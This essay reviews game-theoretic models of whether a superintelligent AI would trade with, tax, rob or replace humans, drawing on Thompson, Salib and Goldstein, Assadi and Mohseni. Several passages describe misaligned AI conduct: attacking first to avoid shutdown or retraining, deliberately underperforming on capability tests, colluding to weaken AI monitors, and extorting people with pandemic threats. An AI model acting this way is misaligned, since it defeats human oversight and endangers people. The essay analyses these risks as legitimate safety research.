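| 0.98 | 345 | 1,500 | 1,800 | Replace |

With these numbers, the AI seizes everything if δ is below about 0.74, taxes people if δ is between 0.74 and 0.95, and replaces them if δ is above 0.95. Patience protects people in Thompson's paper, but here it favours the large immediate expense of replacing them, as it does in the choice between paying mosquitoes and exterminating them. If the machines get cheaper and K falls to 100, the AI will replace people at any δ above 0.9. An AI that planned to replace people could also seize their zinc first, which would make replacement attractive at an even lower δ.

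Machines can be more useful to the AI than people even if they produce less. If people produce 100 units but stop trying when the AI takes more than 30, the AI does better with machines that produce 40, because it keeps everything they make.

The extension assumes that people and machines can't both use the mines. If the machines could work elsewhere, the AI might build them and keep taxing people. The danger is therefore greatest if people are using something the machines need.

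A good substitute also weakens the case for paying in advance, because it raises I, the value of ignoring people. If E stays at 50 and I rises from 30 to 45, the required patience rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If I exceeds E, the AI won't pay in advance, however patient it is.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But they might still be unable to pay, since it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that already had everything it needed.

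### Ideas instead of zinc

Zinc is relatively easy to tax because the AI can measure what comes out of a mine and notice if the miners are holding back. Ideas would be much harder to tax. A captive mathematician could keep a promising approach to herself or not try, and from the outside this might look just like failure. An AI that wanted her ideas would have more reason to reward her than to threaten her. Even if it could read her mind, it couldn't seize an idea before she had it. In this respect, Thompson's argument about goods that don't yet exist is even stronger for ideas than for zinc.

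Paying for ideas in advance is harder, though. If a shipment of zinc doesn't arrive, the AI knows the seller has broken the agreement, but a mathematician who doesn't deliver a proof may have done her best and failed. Paying on delivery is also a problem, because the AI can't judge an idea without seeing it, and once it has seen the idea, it has no need to pay.

The biggest difference between ideas and materials is that the AI has to buy each idea only once. A factory that uses up a tonne of zinc needs another, but an AI that has learned a proof can use it forever. A cleverer buyer is also more likely to have thought of your idea already, while a tonne of zinc can be just as useful to it.

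### Contracts for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, in the hope that humans and AIs would then have more to lose from a fight. The paper is mainly about AIs at least as capable as humans, which may fall well short of superintelligence.

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that built it. If the company finds that the AI has the wrong goals, it can switch the AI off or retrain it. This gives the AI a reason to attack first, which gives people a reason to attack even sooner. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

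A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a vaccine in exchange for some compute. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

This calculation values a deal in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that is true only up to a point. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, one deal a day forever is worth about 22,000 today, but one deal a week is worth only about 3,200, so attacking would be worth more however long the trade might have lasted. The numbers are only illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, but their argument,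 like Thompson's, depends on the AI being patient.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side can trade safely only if the other doesn't attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore also want AI rights to signal that people intend to cooperate. They cite evidence that trade encourages peace. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups. This is encouraging, but both groups were human, and neither could do without the other as completely as a superintelligence might do without us.

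Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal would fail if people had nothing left to sell. An AI might trade for human resources at first, but once it had bought them, it would keep trading only if it had a reason to want human work. They imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and pays people to maintain its servers so that it can use its compute for mathematics. The AI doesn't need these people's ideas about primes, because it is much better than they are at finding new methods.

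In a LessWrong discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that this depends partly on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. He also mentioned cost disease, the tendency for spending to shift towards work that machines haven't made cheaper. That shift would help people only while such work existed.

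Salib and Goldstein also make an exception for the most capable AIs. War usually destroys resources that the two sides could have shared. If it would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, and both could get more by sharing what war would destroy. But an "arbitrarily powerful" AI could win while losing almost nothing and would gain almost nothing from trade, so it would have no reason to cooperate.

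Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to apply. It would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything else and worked too quickly for people to destroy what the AI wanted. They may be right, but a superintelligence would by definition be better than any human at designing such weapons. To keep AIs from becoming so powerful, Salib and Goldstein would deny them any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. Those limits would have to take effect while people could still enforce them.

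### Property without work

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that if AIs owned property too, they would be reluctant to rob humans, because each AI would fear that it might be next. This would protect people even if they had no useful work to do. They could live off land and shares, like the farmer who stops farming and rents her field to a data centre. The protection would come from the AIs' need to trust one another, not from human intelligence.

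Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi says the other 49 American states could seize the roughly $1 trillion worth of property in Alaska, since they could change the Constitution to allow it and Alaska couldn't win a war against them. He argues that they don't because a seizure would make everyone else worry about their own property and give them less reason to work. He adds that after the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse.

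Filan objects that the AIs could distinguish those who do useful work from those who don't. An AI with a job could then support robbing idle humans without fearing for itself. Assadi replies that newer AIs will eventually make that AI obsolete too, and it will want to keep its savings when they do. This reply assumes that AI keeps improving, so it doesn't apply to the best possible AIs, which would never become obsolete.

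Assadi replies that even those AIs might need weaker ones to work for them. Suppose the strongest AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the strongest robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck those computers first, and that small, cheap AIs might always be the best choice for simple jobs. Nobody knows who is right, because it depends on how easily AIs could protect their hardware and replace each other. Assadi's argument wouldn't work if a single AI ruled everything, as in Thompson's third situation, because there would be no other independent AIs for it to frighten.

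Filan also asks why people's fear of AI doesn't make them kinder to pigs. If the strong spared the weak to set an example for those stronger still, people who expected superintelligence should already be giving up pork. He thinks that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian, though they are more likely to be than others. Assadi replies that pigs don't respect anybody's rights, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming.

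He also says that a party can keep its property without understanding everything a stronger party does. A man selling ice cream on a beach may not understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. That is true, but Amazon has to obey courts and police that are stronger than it is, and a superintelligence might not have to.

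## A bargain in which one side stops needing the other: Mohseni's model

Thompson and Assadi ask whether a powerful AI would rob people. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026), Aydin Mohseni asks whether peaceful bargaining with such an AI would leave people better off than they were before AI existed. He concludes that if the AI is indifferent to them, a bargain can keep them better off only while they have some leverage over it. Once they lose that leverage, they depend on the AI's alignment.

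Mohseni answers people who expect the relationship to stay good for other reasons. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson expects people to keep their bargaining power as long as AI works with them instead of replacing them. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, thinks AI will stay subservient because humans will set its goals. Robin Hanson, another economist, trusts a law that both sides accept, under which people could retire on income from what they own.

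### The disagreement point

A party's disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails. Neither side will accept less than its own disagreement point, but bargaining doesn't guarantee either side more.

Suppose a farmer who lives alone harvests 100 sacks of grain a year. A stranger arrives with tools that would raise the harvest to 150 sacks. The stranger could also seize most of the land and leave the farmer with 40. The farmer agrees to keep 50 sacks and hand over 100 without a fight. Both do better than they would without a deal, but the farmer has half as much grain as before the stranger came.

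Biologists call a relationship a mutualism if both partners do better than they would without each other, so the right comparison for the farmer is with the original 100 sacks. In the story of Freedonia and Sylvania, this distinction didn't matter, because the Sylvanians could always go back to working alone. People might be unable to go back to life before AI, even if an AI never attacked them, because it could outbid them for land, energy and materials.

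### When both sides can gain

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The result depends on four quantities:

- κ is the AI's capability, which is how much of what it wants it could make with all the resources and full human cooperation.
- θ is its independence, the fraction of that output it could still make without people. At 0 it needs them completely, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
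- x_h is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- α is the AI's alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare compared with its own goal, from 0 to 1.

In Mohseni's model, AI makes resources more productive, so people can be as well off as before with a smaller share of them. Their welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share and s is how productive AI has made resources. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. The share that gives them the same welfare with AI, x_h, is 1/s. If s is 10, they need a tenth of the resources.

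Now take an AI that doesn't care about people, so α is 0. If it does without them, it keeps all the resources and makes κθ. If it gives them a share x and they cooperate, it makes κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from cooperation only if x is less than 1 − θ, while people gain only if x is more than x_h. They also need a certain share, w, to keep up the work and institutions that the AI relies on. Both sides can gain only if

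θ < 1 − (the larger of x_h and w)

If s is 10 and w is no more than 0.1, the limit is 0.9. An AI with an independence of 0.8 would be willing to give people any share of the resources below a fifth, so a share of 0.15 would suit both sides. At 0.95, it would give them less than a twentieth, which would leave their welfare below 0.39, compared with the 0.632 they started with.

Capability doesn't appear in this condition because it multiplies what the AI gets with people and without them equally. If κ is 100 and θ is 0.8, the AI gets 80 alone and 85 when it gives people a 0.15 share. If κ is 1,000, it gets 800 alone and 850 with them. It prefers to cooperate in both cases, so a wide capability gap doesn't end the exchange by itself, which is a point for the hopeful side.

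But even when both sides could gain, they may not agree on a division that benefits both. An AI might have more bargaining power because it is more patient or acts faster. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, people get only their disagreement point or the share that keeps them working, whichever is better for them. Suppose s is 10, w is 0.05 and people would lose half their old welfare if bargaining failed. They would get about 0.39, even if the AI could make nothing without them.

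Mohseni also tested the model on 16,384 combinations of parameter values. The condition held in 62.3 per cent of them, but both sides ended up better off in only 36.8 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities. On a path he drew to illustrate how AI might develop, people stopped benefiting when the AI's independence reached about 0.34, before the limit of 0.67, because its bargaining power had grown.

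### Does a more capable AI need people less?

The proof of the exchange result takes only a few lines, so its assumptions matter more than its mathematics. The most important assumption is that θ rises with κ. Mohseni doesn't prove this, but he points out that AI would stop depending on humans if it could do all human work, or if robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. He also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it gains bargaining power, people lose more if bargaining fails, and they can do less damage to the AI relative to what it produces.

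Whether independence rises with capability depends on what people supply. Suppose their ideas add 5 units to the AI's output, however capable it is. When κ is 10, the AI would lose half its output without those ideas, so θ is 0.5. When κ is 50, θ is 0.9, which is already the limit in the earlier example, and when κ is 1,000, θ is 0.995. In this case, rising capability does end the mutualism, because the fixed human contribution becomes a smaller share of the AI's output.

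Suppose instead that people run power stations that supply half the AI's computers. Losing those workers would halve the AI's output whether κ was 10 or 1,000, so θ would stay at 0.5 until machines could run the stations. Human thinking is probably more like the first case, judging by how little people now add to chess programs. An AI might therefore need human technicians for longer than human thinkers.

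Two things could keep independence below the limit. New jobs for humans might keep appearing, which Mohseni accepts is possible. The limit also rises as technology improves. If s rises from 10 to 100, people need only a hundredth of the resources to be as well off as before, and as long as w is equally small, both sides can gain until θ reaches 0.99. For exchange to stop working, the AI's independence would have to grow faster than the benefits its technology brings to people. But if θ reaches 1, exchange fails however productive the technology is.

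People could also have leverage over the AI because they could damage it. If they could destroy a tenth of its output at full productivity when bargaining failed, an AI with an independence of 0.95 would give up almost 0.15 of the resources to avoid that. This would keep people above their old welfare, but it wouldn't be a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people didn't exist. It would also have a reason to disarm them. The threat would fade if the AI grew and people's ability to do damage didn't. Destroying 5 units would remove half the AI's output when κ is 10, but only half a per cent when κ is 1,000.

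### How much an AI would have to care

Once θ is 1 and people can't do any damage, everything depends on α. To leave people as well off as before, the AI has to give up κx_h of its own output, and what it gets in return is human welfare of b, or about 0.632. If κ is 100 and x_h is 0.1, it gives up 10 units of what it wants. It will do this only if it values a unit of human welfare at least 16 times as much as a unit of its own output. In general, Mohseni shows that its alignment has to be at least

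κx_h / (κx_h + b)

This minimum holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it needs more than this. The table shows both figures for x_h = 0.1.

| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the units the model uses for welfare and output. But the requirement approaches 1, or perfect alignment, in any fixed units.

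It does so only if the AI's goals are insatiable, which Mohseni also assumes. In his model, this means that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes increasingly valuable to it relative to what that unit is worth to people. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would have insatiable goals, but one that wanted to keep a single factory running would not.

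When Mohseni reran his 16,384 combinations with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, none required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with 42 per cent before. The required alignment also stops rising if human productivity keeps up with the AI's capability. If s always equals κ, it stays at 0.73 even when the AI has all the bargaining power. So the model gives good reason to think that an AI that didn't need people would have to care about them somewhat, but much weaker reason to think it would have to care almost perfectly.

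The requirement would also be harder to meet if the AI cared about the wrong thing. An AI trained to please people might value high ratings, which only partly reflect their welfare. If only half of what it counts as human welfare depends on how people are actually doing, an alignment of 0.94 has the same effect as one of about 0.89.

### Promises from an AI that is getting stronger

While an AI still needs people, it could promise to treat them well later. Suppose people get a payoff of 60 from their deal with today's AI. A much stronger AI could easily give them 200, and today's AI promises that it will. But once the AI no longer needs them, it can give them only 20. People who foresee this will halt its development if they can and keep their 60, even though both sides would prefer the 200.

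Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they use it to explain why a declining country may attack a rising one. A promise that the AI couldn't break would solve it, but the enforcement would have to keep working against an AI that might eventually be smart enough to find a way around it. Mohseni argues that people should negotiate such commitments while they can still halt development, because terms agreed later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

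An AI that cared enough about people wouldn't need to make binding promises, but one that cared only moderately could make the problem worse. In one of his examples, Mohseni counted how often people would halt development when both sides could have gained from continuing. With an alignment of 0, they did so in 65 per cent of the situations he tried. The figure rose to 86 per cent at 0.8, then fell to 43 per cent at 0.99 and zero at 0.998. The moderately aligned AI treated people so well while it was weak that they had more to lose by letting it become strong.

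People would also have to know when to halt. If they planned to halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI would have a reason to do badly on capability tests, provided it could do so easily and with little risk of detection. Even an AI with good intentions would have this reason, because it couldn't help anyone after being halted. People could then learn little about an AI's capability from poor results, or about its goals from evidence that it had underperformed on purpose. Mohseni cites research in which people got language models to underperform deliberately on such tests.

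This part of the model overstates humanity's power by treating people as a single party that can stop AI development whenever they choose. In practice, rival companies and governments would all have to stop, and each would have to trust the others to do the same.

### Generous AIs that lose ground

So far, the model has treated AI as one party too. But developers make many versions of an AI, and some spread more than others. Suppose an aligned version leaves people a tenth of the resources, while a misaligned version keeps everything. If versions grow in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned one will spread faster unless it faces a penalty. That penalty might come from monitors, developers who retire the version or customers who stop using it.

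If monitors catch the misaligned version half the time and remove 30 per cent of its resources, its expected loss is 15 per cent. This is more than the 10 per cent that the aligned version gives away, so the misaligned version dies out. If monitors catch it only 30 per cent of the time, its expected loss is 9 per cent and it takes over. More generous AIs need stronger protection, because if the aligned version left people 20 per cent of the resources, even an expected loss of 15 per cent would be too small.

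Using AIs as monitors adds another danger. If misaligned AIs don't report each other, each one that joins the population weakens the monitoring. In the first example, misaligned AIs would die out if they started with less than a third of the resources, but take over if they started with more.

One very caring AI wouldn't be enough to protect people either. AIs that care about human welfare all benefit when one of them provides for people, so each would like the others to do it. The most caring AIs give the most and so grow the slowest. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to x_h or lower.

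The model's result depends on the assumption that AIs spread by keeping resources for themselves. Today, companies decide which models to copy, and they would presumably retire one that refused to share its output. The assumption fits AIs that own property and copy themselves without permission, so Salib and Goldstein's ban on unsupervised copying would help.

### Which people would keep their leverage?

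Suppose the AI has only one chip factory, and two towns each have the workers to run it. If one town asks for a fifth of the factory's output, the other will offer to do the work for less. They keep undercutting each other until the price falls to their disagreement point. The AI needs the factory as much as ever, but neither town gains from that need. The towns could hold out for a better price only by bargaining together.

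Rivalry between AIs helps people more. AIs that compete for human partners will bid up the human share, but never above 1 − θ. If θ is 0.95, the best offer is 0.05, which is half of what people need when s is 10.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that human intelligence will give people bargaining power, because so many people can offer it. If a mathematician asked for too much, an AI could replace her with another mathematician long before it could replace her with a machine. So condition (2) can fail for each person even while it holds for humanity as a whole. Only someone with a very rare talent, or a union of nearly all mathematicians, could hold out for much more.

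The people with the most leverage might instead be those who control chips and power supplies. In Mohseni's example, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs. Even with no alignment, this elite stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92. For the same result, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. The gap exists because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more if bargaining failed. If those two values are the same for both groups, the majority needs no alignment when θ is 0.5. The assumption seems reasonable, though, because a few owners can act together much more easily than billions of other people can. The majority might then depend on whether the elite cared about them.

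### Mitochondria, fungi and farm animals

The paper seems to have no published replies yet, but Mohseni anticipates several objections. One is that very unequal partners have stayed together in nature for a long time. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, but most complex cells still have mitochondria.

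He replies that such relationships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. His example of what happens when the need ends is *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lives in the low-oxygen guts of animals such as chinchillas. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* reports that researchers searched its genome for traces of a mitochondrion and found none.

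Many microbes in such places have kept shrunken mitochondria that play no part in releasing energy. One important job of these remnants is to help assemble the iron–sulphur clusters that many proteins need. *Monocercomonoides* makes the clusters with genes it acquired from bacteria. Its closest relative has similar genes but still has a mitochondrial remnant. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* infers that the substitute probably arrived first and the mitochondrion disappeared later. The objection from the capability gap predicts the same order of events for humans.

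But cells rarely lose their mitochondria completely. According to *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (2023), *Monocercomonoides* is the only organism conclusively shown to have done so, though its whole group of about 140 known species may have too. Dependence can evidently last a very long time. However, a cell has to chance upon a substitute for what it depends on, whereas an AI could set out to design one.

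Plants and the fungi in their roots provide more mixed evidence. The fungi supply minerals in exchange for carbon. *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants* (2025) finds that some plants, such as *Brocchinia*, seem to have lost their fungi when they began to get minerals from insects. But another group lost its fungi before it became carnivorous, so not every partnership ends because a substitute has appeared.

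Cheating doesn't necessarily destroy these partnerships. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* (2018) notes that honest partners and cheats can coexist over long evolutionary periods. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025) finds, in a model, that repeated mutual benefit can be enough to keep a partnership stable, partly because cheating may not benefit the cheat. This is a reason to doubt that misaligned AIs would always spread unless punished. It is less relevant to an AI that has stopped needing people, because in these partnerships each side still gets something from the other.

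Domesticated species are a better comparison for the long run, but not an encouraging one. Biologists measure success by survival and reproduction, and by that standard chickens have benefited greatly from humans. Mohseni instead measures how well off each party is, which is what matters to people who hope for a good future. If humans survived as chickens have, the AI would decide how they lived and whether they had children.

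### Cheap to keep, easy to ignore

Another objection is that AI may make the economy so large that looking after people would take almost none of its output. Mohseni agrees that this would reduce the alignment needed. But an AI that didn't need, fear or care about people would still lose a little by leaving them anything, just as the billionaire in Yudkowsky's example would by giving away $77.

In the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett gives a better reason for optimism. He argues that as a group loses power, it becomes easier to harm, but others also have less reason to harm it. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today. If they controlled the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them. An AI might likewise fight humans while they were powerful but ignore them after they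 lost that power.

Barnett recognises that humans might be more like wild animals than hunter-gatherers, and people kill wild animals unintentionally when they clear a forest. He thinks people would fare better than animals because they can make agreements, because AIs might spare the weak for the reason Assadi gives, and because people might enhance their minds to keep up.

Mohseni accepts part of this. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, a failed bargain ends the mutualism but leaves people no worse off than before. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly treats indifference as one of several ways people and a misaligned AI might avoid catastrophe. The disagreement is about whether the AI would want the land, energy and materials that people use. An AI with insatiable goals would, and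 hunter-gatherers have often lost land that somebody else wanted.

Barnett also doubts that people would end up worse off than if AI had never existed, even if an AI extorted things from them, because it would make the economy so much more productive. He expects people could still retire comfortably, but admits he hasn't fully defended this. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the difficulty with an AI that offers not to release a pandemic if people pay it enough to double its wealth. They accept, and both sides do better than if it had carried out the threat. Five minutes later, it can make the same threat and ask for more. As people's position gets worse, they would accept worse deals, until they might agree to die painlessly because the alternative was to die in a war.

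Byrnes is describing a falling disagreement point, which is what a side gets if there is no deal. A more productive economy would help people only if they kept enough of its output. In Mohseni's model, nothing ensures that they would once the AI did not need, fear or care about them.

Being left alone might keep people alive and comfortable, but it wouldn't give them any say over what the AI did, and comfort might not be enough for them. Mohseni considers people who also value being able to correct the AI, so much that no increase in comfort would make up for losing all control. Even an AI with modest goals would then need some alignment to accept correction, because correction might stop it from achieving them. The better human oversight works, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. Suppose people give control half the weight in their welfare, and the AI fully achieves its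 goal if nobody corrects it. If full control gives people an even chance of correcting the AI, an AI with all the bargaining power needs an alignment of at least 0.5 to accept full control. If the chance is 90 per cent, it needs at least 0.64.

### Who would enforce the law?

The remaining objection is that institutions protect weak people from strong ones, and could protect humans from AI. For example, *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance". Salib and Goldstein's contracts for AIs are another version of this hope.

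Mohseni answers that institutions work in his model only while the threat of lost trade or penalties is enough to keep the AI from breaking the rules. Once that threat was too weak, a law could bind the AI only if it had an enforcer. If the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on whether that AI cared about them. If the AI remained a tool, they would depend on whoever controlled it.

An AI might also be built to obey the law without anyone forcing it to. Mohseni counts this as a form of alignment, which makes his conclusion harder to dispute but less informative. In his model, α measures how much an AI cares about human welfare. An AI built to obey property law could have an α of 0 and still leave people's land alone. His calculations don't apply to such an AI, so they can't show how reliable its obedience would have to be. Developers might find it easier to build than an AI that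 cared about people, but they would still have to make sure it kept obeying when nobody could punish it.
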